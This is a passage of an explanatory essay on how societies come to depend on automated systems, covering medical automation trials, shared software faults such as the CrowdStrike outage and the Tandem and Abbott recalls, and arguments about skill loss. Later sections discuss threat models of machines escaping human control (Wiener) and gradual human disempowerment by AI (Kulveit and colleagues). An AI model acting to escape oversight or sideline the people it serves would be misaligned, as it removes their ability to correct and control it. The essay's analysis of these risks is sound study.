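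The results for premature babies are similar. They often need extra oxygen, but too much can damage their eyes and lungs, so nurses keep adjusting the supply. Automatic control keeps blood oxygen within its target range for longer than manual control does. Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) tested whether babies benefit from this in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, a trial of 1,082 infants born before 28 weeks, run at 32 units in Europe and China. Of those with automatic control, 39% died or had a serious complication of the lungs, bowel or eyes, compared with 41% under manual control. In both groups, 9% died. The trial stopped early because recruitment was too slow, so a small benefit remains possible.

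A program can therefore keep a reading closer to its target without saving more patients. Nurses may already keep the reading close enough, or the illness may affect survival far more than a small improvement in control does. Franz and colleagues still think hospitals might use automatic oxygen control to reduce nurses' workload. They recorded four serious incidents involving the software, none with apparent harm, and want each program tested before routine use.

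### One at a time or all at once

An average failure rate doesn't show when the failures happen. Suppose 100,000 people use the same device, and each device has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping in a given year. About 100 devices will stop each year, or roughly two a week. In a bad year there might be 120. A supplier can keep enough spare devices for that, and a clinic can look after two patients a week.

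Now suppose the devices never fail individually, but one defect in their common software has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of stopping all of them. This is a shared fault. The expected number of failures is the same:

independent faults: 100,000 users × 1/1,000 = 100 failures a year

shared fault: 1/1,000 × 100,000 users = 100 failures a year

In 999 years out of 1,000, on average, nothing happens. In the remaining year, 100,000 people lose their devices on the same day.

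The shared fault does more harm than independent faults because help is limited. Say clinics and suppliers can rescue 500 users a day, and 1 in 100 of those who get no help on the first day dies. If the faults are independent, everyone affected gets help and nobody dies. The shared fault leaves 99,500 people without help that day, and 995 of them die. Averaged over 1,000 years, that is about one death a year, even though the two devices looked equally reliable.

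Trials are poor at detecting faults shared by many devices. Doubling the number of participants doubles the chance of seeing an individual device fail, but doesn't change the chance that a shared fault will occur during the trial. At the rate above, a year of records from 170,000 users would contain about 170 independent failures but have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing the shared one. Only studying more years or more kinds of device would raise the chance of seeing a shared fault.

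### An app, a sensor and a security update

Real shared faults are usually milder than this example. On 12 February 2024 the American company Tandem released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that lets people view and partly control their insulin pumps. The app could crash, the phone would restart it automatically, and it would crash again. Each cycle sent more Bluetooth traffic to the pump, which could drain its battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin, even if the pump's dosing program was working correctly.

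The FDA's notice, *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, lists 224 reported injuries and no deaths by 15 April 2024. It also lists 85,863 recalled devices, which the FDA's recall database describes as "applications", so this figure counts copies of the app, not people harmed. In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations. The company counted only confirmed high blood sugar or events that needed medical treatment, which may be why its number is lower. Neither figure shows how many people would have had high blood sugar that day anyway.

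The batteries ran down at different times, and users usually got a low-battery alert, so the fault did not affect everyone on the same night. The most useful official advice was to charge the pump before going to sleep and carry backup supplies for taking insulin. The first correction did not fully work, and Tandem released another on 20 August, more than six months after the faulty version.

A false sensor reading can be harder to notice than a dead pump. In November 2025 the American company Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings that were too low. A person who trusts such a reading may eat sugar or skip insulin, and either one raises their blood sugar. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. Although the fault arose in manufacturing, any program that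 sets insulin doses from false readings repeats the mistake every few minutes.

Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States. By 7 January 2026, the number of serious injuries had risen to 860 and the number of deaths was still seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. Abbott calls these events "potentially associated" with the fault, while the FDA calls them "associated". People with diabetes also have emergencies when their sensors work, so the reports do not prove that false readings caused all the injuries or deaths. But some people harmed by a false reading may never have reported it.

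The Abbott case also shows a kind of fault that trials of automation can miss. Many insulin trials gave both groups the same kind of sensor and automated the dosing for only one. If all the sensors had read low, both groups would have been harmed, and comparing them might not have revealed the problem. In the Abbott case, patients were supposed to do a finger-prick test when a reading did not match how they felt, so someone who felt nothing unusual had no reason to do one.

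The third fault was in Falcon, a CrowdStrike program that protects computers from intruders and does not treat patients. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Many of these computers were in large organisations. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, about a third.

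Tully and colleagues found 1,098 disrupted services at these hospitals and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans and records and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but 43 took more than two days. Technicians had to repair each computer by hand, so recovery depended on how many technicians a hospital could spare. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), published on the day of the outage, described delayed and cancelled procedures, diverted patients and failures at local emergency call centres. About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

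These numbers measure lost computer services, not injuries. Tully and colleagues scanned hospitals' internet connections from outside, covered only hospitals that use one brand of record system, and did not ask whether patients were harmed. An online monitoring service may go down while the bedside monitor keeps working, so the scans provide little evidence about whether ventilators stopped. They do show that one supplier's mistake affected hundreds of hospitals within hours.

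### How to keep a shared fault small

A company can send an update to a few users first and wait for problems to appear before sending it to the rest. If it starts with 1,000 of 100,000 devices, a defect that stops them immediately affects 1% of users, and clinics can probably cope. According to Intelligent Tech Channels, CrowdStrike promised staged updates after the outage and gave customers more control over when and where updates arrive. Before the outage, it had not put updates like the faulty one through the same tests as its software, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

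Pausing a rollout works best for catching faults that appear quickly. Tandem began its recall 35 days after it released the app, so a one-day pause would probably have missed the battery drain. But when an update repairs a dangerous fault, a longer pause leaves people who are still waiting for it exposed to that fault for longer.

Using different suppliers also limits the damage. MD+DI's *Tandem’s Recalled Insulin Pump App Connected to 224 Injuries* reports that the Tandem recall did not include people who used the Android version of the app. The CrowdStrike update did not affect computers running Linux or macOS, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Suppose two suppliers each serve half of the 100,000 users and each has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a shared fault. An outage is then about twice as likely as with one supplier, but it stops only 50,000 devices. If the two faults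 are independent, the chance that both happen in the same year is one in a million.

Different brands may not be independent, since they can use the same parts. Three of the six commercial insulin systems in Kadiyala and colleagues' review share glucose readings through an app from the sensor maker Dexcom, and participants in Ware and colleagues' study used a Dexcom sensor with a fourth. Variety also makes training harder, because nurses on a ward with three models of ventilator get less practice on each one.

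A device that does all its work locally can keep going when the network fails. It can't be updated remotely, which keeps out bad updates but also urgent repairs. Local operation also would not have protected someone wearing a faulty Abbott sensor.

Advocates of automation also reply that people have shared faults. An epidemic can fill an intensive care unit and send its nurses home sick in the same week. A wrong guideline can lead thousands of doctors to make the same mistake. A self-adjusting ventilator protects patients from some of this because it keeps working when staff are ill and needs fewer adjustments from them. Any fair comparison has to include both software crashes and nights when two nurses are doing the work of five.

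Staff shortages and shared software defects differ in degree. A short-staffed ward can still put its sickest patients first, but staff can't make that choice when a defect stops every machine. Software is easier to repair, however, since one correction can reach every user, whereas training a nurse takes years. The worst case is a software failure during a staff shortage, because hospitals that lose their computers fall back on paper and manual procedures, which need more staff than usual. Tully and colleagues say hospitals often prepare poorly for using these procedures.

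### When a net benefit answers the worry

Suppose automation prevents 50 deaths a year among the 100,000 users in the example, but has the shared fault that would kill 995 of them. If the fault has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year, it kills about one person a year on average, so automation still saves a net 49 lives a year. Automation would prevent more deaths than it caused unless the fault occurred more often than about once in 20 years (50 ÷ 995 is about 5% a year). Telling a patient to refuse the pump because she might one day be helpless would therefore be bad advice.

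The same calculation doesn't justify leaving her without a backup. If every user had an injection pen and knew how to use it, most of the 995 might survive, and the pumps would still save 50 lives each year. Trials like those above compare automation with manual care, so they don't show whether automation works better with a backup.

Trials also provide little evidence about what happens when people have to go back to manual care. The comparison groups stayed in practice because they dosed insulin or adjusted ventilators by hand every day. A user whose pump stops after ten years of automation may do worse than the comparison group did, because unused skills fade, even if the pump had helped as much as the trial found.

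For some people this hardly matters. The parents of a very premature baby had no such skill to lose, and they need a ward with spare equipment and enough nurses. A frail person who lives alone with an insulin pump is in a worse position. Kadiyala and colleagues note that the trials in older adults included few frail people with serious cognitive impairment. *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026), a statement by European and American diabetes associations, calls for more data on pump use by older people who cannot cope with emergencies such as a pump malfunction. Until those data exist, no one can predict from the average benefit in healthier people whether such a user would survive if her pump stopped overnight.

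## From dependence to helplessness

Two people can use a device equally while one depends on it far more. For example, a frail man who lives alone and a retired nurse with the same illness may both wear the same model of insulin pump all day. If both pumps stop, the nurse injects her insulin with a pen and is inconvenienced for a week, but the man may be in hospital by the next evening.

### The cost of doing without

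One way to measure dependence is to ask how much worse things would be if the system stopped and the person switched to the best alternative within reach:

dependence = outcome with the system − outcome with the best available alternative

Suppose a user's blood sugar is in range 70% of the time with a pump and 60% when she doses by hand. Her dependence on the pump is the difference, 10 percentage points. It rises to 20 if she falls out of practice and could manage only 50% by hand, or if she keeps her skill and a better pump takes her to 80%. If the pump then failed, she would go back to 60% in the second case, but in the first she would be worse off than if she had never had a pump. So growing dependence is a cause for alarm only if the alternative has got worse.

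The alternative can get worse without any change in the machine or its user. A pharmacy may stop stocking injection pens, or the neighbour who knew how to start the generator may move away. The length of the failure matters too. A farmer may manage the barn's vents by hand for a night, but he can't tend them constantly for a month.

Dependence is reversible if people can rebuild the alternative before they need it, without more harm or expense than they can bear. Most of the adults who went back to dosing their own insulin after eight weeks of full automation managed it within days, but they would not have had that long after a sudden pump failure. Dependence on a treatment can also be irreversible without being dependence on a particular machine. Someone with type 1 diabetes will almost certainly need insulin for life, but can change pumps or go back to a pen.

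### Helplessness and learned helplessness

Someone can depend heavily on a machine and still cope when it fails. They become helpless when they can see harm coming but lack the means, knowledge or time to prevent it. Psychologists use the term "learned helplessness" for a different problem, in which a person stops trying even though action would work.

The term "learned helplessness" comes from experiments on dogs by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier in the 1960s. Some dogs could stop electric shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but could not stop them. The researchers later put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, but most of the others sat and endured them. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions made no difference.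 In 2016 they reversed part of this account, arguing from later brain research that passivity is the natural response to prolonged harm and that animals learn that they have control.

A patient is helpless if her insulin pump has failed, her injection pen is empty and no pharmacy is open. Another patient whose pump has failed may have a full pen but leave it in the drawer, because years of disappointing results have convinced her that nothing she does affects her blood sugar. Her helplessness is learned. She needs coaching and a few successes, but coaching would not help the first patient, who has no insulin to inject.

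An institution can be helpless even if all its staff are competent. Suppose a shared fault stops all 20 ventilators in a hospital. Each patient needs someone squeezing a bag, so the hospital needs 20 trained people at a time, or 60 a day in eight-hour shifts. If only 12 are on duty, eight patients have nobody to ventilate them. During the polio epidemic of 1952, a Copenhagen hospital met this need by recruiting about 1,500 students, who took turns ventilating patients by hand for months. Hospital staff might also develop learned helplessness. For example, nurses might stop reporting a faulty alarm because managers ignored the last six reports, even though a new manager would have it repaired.

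A society would be helpless if, for example, its power grid failed and nobody could restart it before people began to die. It would have learned helplessness if it believed that nobody can influence how technology develops. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, attacked this belief among his fellow computer scientists. He called it a self-fulfilling dream and wrote that anyone who accepts large computer systems as inevitable surrenders their humanity. He also made a serious argument that some systems are impossible to give up once adopted.

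### From Butler's machines to Weizenbaum's programs

The fear that whole societies could become helpless is older than the computer. In *Erewhon* (1872), the English novelist Samuel Butler imagined a country that had destroyed most of its machines. Three chapters, called "The Book of the Machines", present the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. Its fictional author argues that machines evolve as species do, only faster, and that people already spend their lives feeding and repairing them. He claims that if people lost every tool and garment at once, along with the knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. He expects machines to become the masters through steps too small to notice, each of which benefits people, rather than through a revolt.

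The Erewhonians scrapped everything invented in the previous 271 years, and a civil war over machines halved the population. A rival writer in the novel replies that machines are only extra limbs, so a spade lengthens a man's forearm without making him its servant. Butler was a satirist, and in a later preface he presented these chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy".

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. Its designers left full instructions, but their successors have each mastered only a part, and nobody understands the whole Machine. The first faults are small, such as a gasping noise in the music, and people complain and then get used to them. Then the apparatus that repairs the Machine needs repair too. When the Machine stops, everyone underground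 dies, though a few exiles survive on the surface.

Forster's story contains nearly every step of the argument for concern, including opacity, lost skill and the lack of a manual fallback. It illustrates how these could combine but isn't evidence that they will, because Forster chose when the Machine would stop and made sure nobody could repair it.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine can escape its makers' control simply by being faster than they are, even if it is no more intelligent. People could probably understand any machine eventually, but perhaps long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would be correct but too late to help. This is close to the condition for rescue, which is that people must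 notice a problem, diagnose it and act, all within the grace time.

Wiener also explained why an off switch is not enough. He compared the people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, someone who lacks information about a machine may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. In another example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure it has the purpose they really want.

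Wiener's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He cited a checkers program that could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play, but the man could have stopped playing at any time. Wiener also worried mostly about machines that would not stop, whereas with life support, people more often need the machine to keep running. His point about information still applies. The staff of the Cleveland fertility clinic had a spare tank and knew how to fill it, but nobody told them that the tank in use was warming.

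Weizenbaum, who taught computer science at MIT, quoted Wiener's essay and said that what Wiener foretold had already happened. He described large government and military programs as patchworks of techniques with no theory behind them. Teams wrote them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them. He contrasted them with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. A user who disputed one of Mathlab's answers could examine the mathematical theory behind it, but users of the patchworks had no such theory to examine.

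According to Weizenbaum, this meant that organisations made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that they could not change those rules, because any large alteration to a program that nobody understood would probably stop it from working. His example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which no one liked but no one could replace because too many people depended on them. He returned to the subject in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that the writer Nicholas Carr quotes in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, Weizenbaum wrote that introducing computers into some human activities may be an "irreversible commitment".

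His example is dated, because most organisations have since stopped using the operating systems of 1972, although this took decades and descendants of IBM's are still running. The book's claim is also narrower than it first sounds. Weizenbaum wrote that society could have survived the post-war period without computers, and that they became essential to its survival only "in the form that the computer itself had been instrumental in shaping". A bank that can't process a day's payments on paper may have to shrink or close, which is serious but different from people dying.

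Ronni Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, described how such a commitment builds up in an ordinary office. When users find a fault that is too elusive or expensive to correct, they can abandon the system or adapt their own behaviour to its quirks. They usually adapt, because they depend on the system too much to consider going back to the older way of working. She also quoted John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who observed that a well-paid employee can't spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. Employees are still free to check the computer's work by hand, but it never seems worth the time on any given day, so after some years nobody in the office has ever done it.

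### Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a modern version of Forster's argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that about 100 billion people have lived and have spent something like a trillion person-years learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. Until now, each generation has had to relearn what the last one knew, because books can store knowledge but cannot use it. Machines can increasingly do both, so people may lose the practical reason to learn. Russell calls the result enfeeblement and thinks it would be very hard to reverse.

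Russell describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that suit each person add up to a result that harms everyone. Any one student may see no point in spending ten years acquiring knowledge that a machine already has, but if every student reasons this way, humanity loses its independence. He adds that well-designed machines might refuse to do everything for us, but that short-sighted people might overrule them. He therefore looks for a remedy in culture more than in engineering.

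While Russell is concerned with what people can do, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines whether anyone has to heed what they want. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do all this work more cheaply, firms and states could prosper without keeping most people content. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

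This process can happen without any plot by the machines. A firm that keeps close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials falls behind its rivals. People also invest less in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes automation even more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the reply that people would notice and use one institution to correct another. If wages collapsed, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for both money and protection, and the state would have less reason to protect them because it would no longer depend on their taxes.

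Their closest real example is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and has less need of its citizens' consent. The example is suggestive, but oil wealth doesn't always undermine democracy. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. No country has yet seen human labour lose nearly all its value, so it isn't known whether today's strong institutions would survive that.

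*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this paper and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual accounts assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a gap in the argument, because the two trends could interfere with each other. A company that dismissed its engineers too early might suffer expensive failures and have to hire people back. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition would soon push the company to try again, but the setback would at least give people time and warning.

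### The reasoning these writers share

The warnings differ in detail, but most of them rely on some version of four claims:

1. People hand a task to a machine because it does the task better or more cheaply.
2. They then stop learning the task and let the alternatives decay, because keeping them up costs money and brings no daily benefit.
3. Eventually nobody can do the task, and nobody can relearn it in the time available.
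4. The machine stops, or does something people don't want.

If all four claims are true, people cannot prevent the harm. Butler's treatise and Forster's story present the first three, and Forster adds a machine that stops. Wiener focuses on a machine that pursues the wrong purpose too quickly for anyone to intervene. Russell considers the loss described in the third claim serious even if the machines never fail. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends least on the third claim, because in their account people lose influence even if they remember how to do everything.

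Claim 1 is true of many tasks. Evidence from pilots, doctors and insulin users partly supports claim 2, and claim 4 is a safe assumption over a long enough period because some kind of failure is likely. Claim 3 is the weakest because it generalizes from individuals to everybody. Every insulin pump user might forget how to dose by hand while thousands of nurses still know. If the pumps failed, the nurses might not reach every user that night, but they could teach them over the following month.

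Russell tries to justify that move with his commons argument, in which nobody will keep a skill if nobody gains by keeping it. In practice, some people do gain. As a skill becomes scarce, those who still have it can charge more if customers see the need. Machines that break down every few weeks keep repairers in business. The incentive is weakest where a machine almost never fails but would fail everywhere at once, because paying people who could replace it seems like a waste of money for years.

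### How a population can lose a skill

If a society needs only some of its members to keep a skill, the next question is how many. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a model that gives an answer. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short of that person, because copying is difficult, but their results vary, and a few lucky or gifted ones do better. The average skill of the population then changes in each generation by

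−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far the typical learner falls short of the person copied, β is how widely learners' results spread, and N is the number of learners. The natural logarithm, ln, grows slowly as N grows, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed shape of the spread. The α term lowers skill, while the other term raises it because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an exceptional result, whom the next generation copies.

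Skill holds steady when the two terms balance, at N = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, that is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With α = 7 and β = 1, the model gives these changes:

| Learners | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 |
| 616 | 0 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 |

*Model 9*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the model, uses fishhooks as an example. If only a few people make good fishhooks, a run of bad luck can end the craft, and nobody is likely to reinvent it. In a large population, someone else carries on the craft. Simple skills have a low α, so they survive in small groups that would lose difficult ones.

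Henrich used the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia around 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the several thousand Tasmanians no longer made bone tools or caught fish with scales, although their ancestors had done both. Henrich thought the island had too few people to maintain its most difficult crafts. But other explanations are possible. For example, the Tasmanians may have given up fishing because other food was more worth the effort, in which case they lost a skill they no longer wanted.

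Critics have also challenged the mathematics of Henrich's model, in which every learner can copy anyone in the population. *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini 2013) divided the population into groups and limited each learner to a realistically small number of people to copy. Total population then had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions. The number of people each learner could copy and the rate of copying errors usually mattered much more. Other critics argue that population size matters in the model only under implausible conditions, such as when learners reliably identify and copy the single best practitioner.

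If Henrich's model does apply to automation, the relevant population is the people still learning the skill. For a nation of 60 million in which 400 people learn to run a grid by hand, that population is 400. Baldini's result suggests that these 400 should train together, so that each can learn from several people instead of one old engineer.

The model fits written and machine-readable knowledge less well. Copying a file does not degrade it, and a learner can study the best practitioner of the past century, not only the best one alive. Good instructions also reduce α. If a manual or an AI tutor lowered α from seven times β to five, the threshold would fall from 616 learners to 83. People could also relearn a skill from documents after a generation in which nobody learned it.

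How well people can recover lost understanding depends on what the documents leave out. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons programme needed a secret material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. Engineers made Fogbank again after years of work and tens of millions of dollars. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they found that the old process had relied on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even thorough records might have omitted it. Naur similarly argued that a program's text does not contain its programmers' theory, and his argument may apply more often as AI writes more of the code.

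### The objections, and the dependence that survives them

Fogbank is also evidence for the view that these fears are exaggerated, because the engineers did relearn the process. Societies often relearn skills they have lost. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it, and started again in 2015 because of worries that an enemy might disrupt the satellites. Books on the method still existed, and some officers remembered it. If a society has years to spare, it may need little more than a training course to recover a forgotten skill.

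It can also be enough for only specialists to have a skill. The Ukrainian recovery showed that few people need to know how to close a circuit breaker, provided that trained crews can reach the substations in time. A skill is safe to forget if something else that works covers the same failure, which is true of many abandoned skills. Hardly any nurse today could run an iron lung, the sealed metal cylinder that kept polio patients breathing, but patients are no worse off because hospitals have better ventilators and hand-operated bags.

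These objections refute the general claim that relying on machines must end in helplessness. They are weaker where harm comes faster than people can relearn the lost skills. A society may rediscover within two years how to run a barn or a ward without software, but the animals and patients who depended on the software when it failed will have died by then. Even specialists who have kept all their skill can be too few when a shared fault stops thousands of machines at once, and patients would die before more could be trained.

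Recovery may also depend on the system that has failed. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so a complete blackout could leave them unable to restart one another. Grid operators therefore keep some "black start" stations, which can start alone using a diesel generator, a battery or falling water. Repair crews also need telephones, and telephone masts need power. A hospital that keeps its emergency instructions online may be unable to read them during an outage unless it also has printed copies.

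Gradual disempowerment could happen even if people forgot nothing, so none of these objections does much to weaken the argument for it. People might remember how to farm but have no land to farm on if AI companies could pay more for it. An effective objection would have to argue either that owners, voters and governments would keep serving people whose work they no longer needed, or that AI will not replace so much of people's work.
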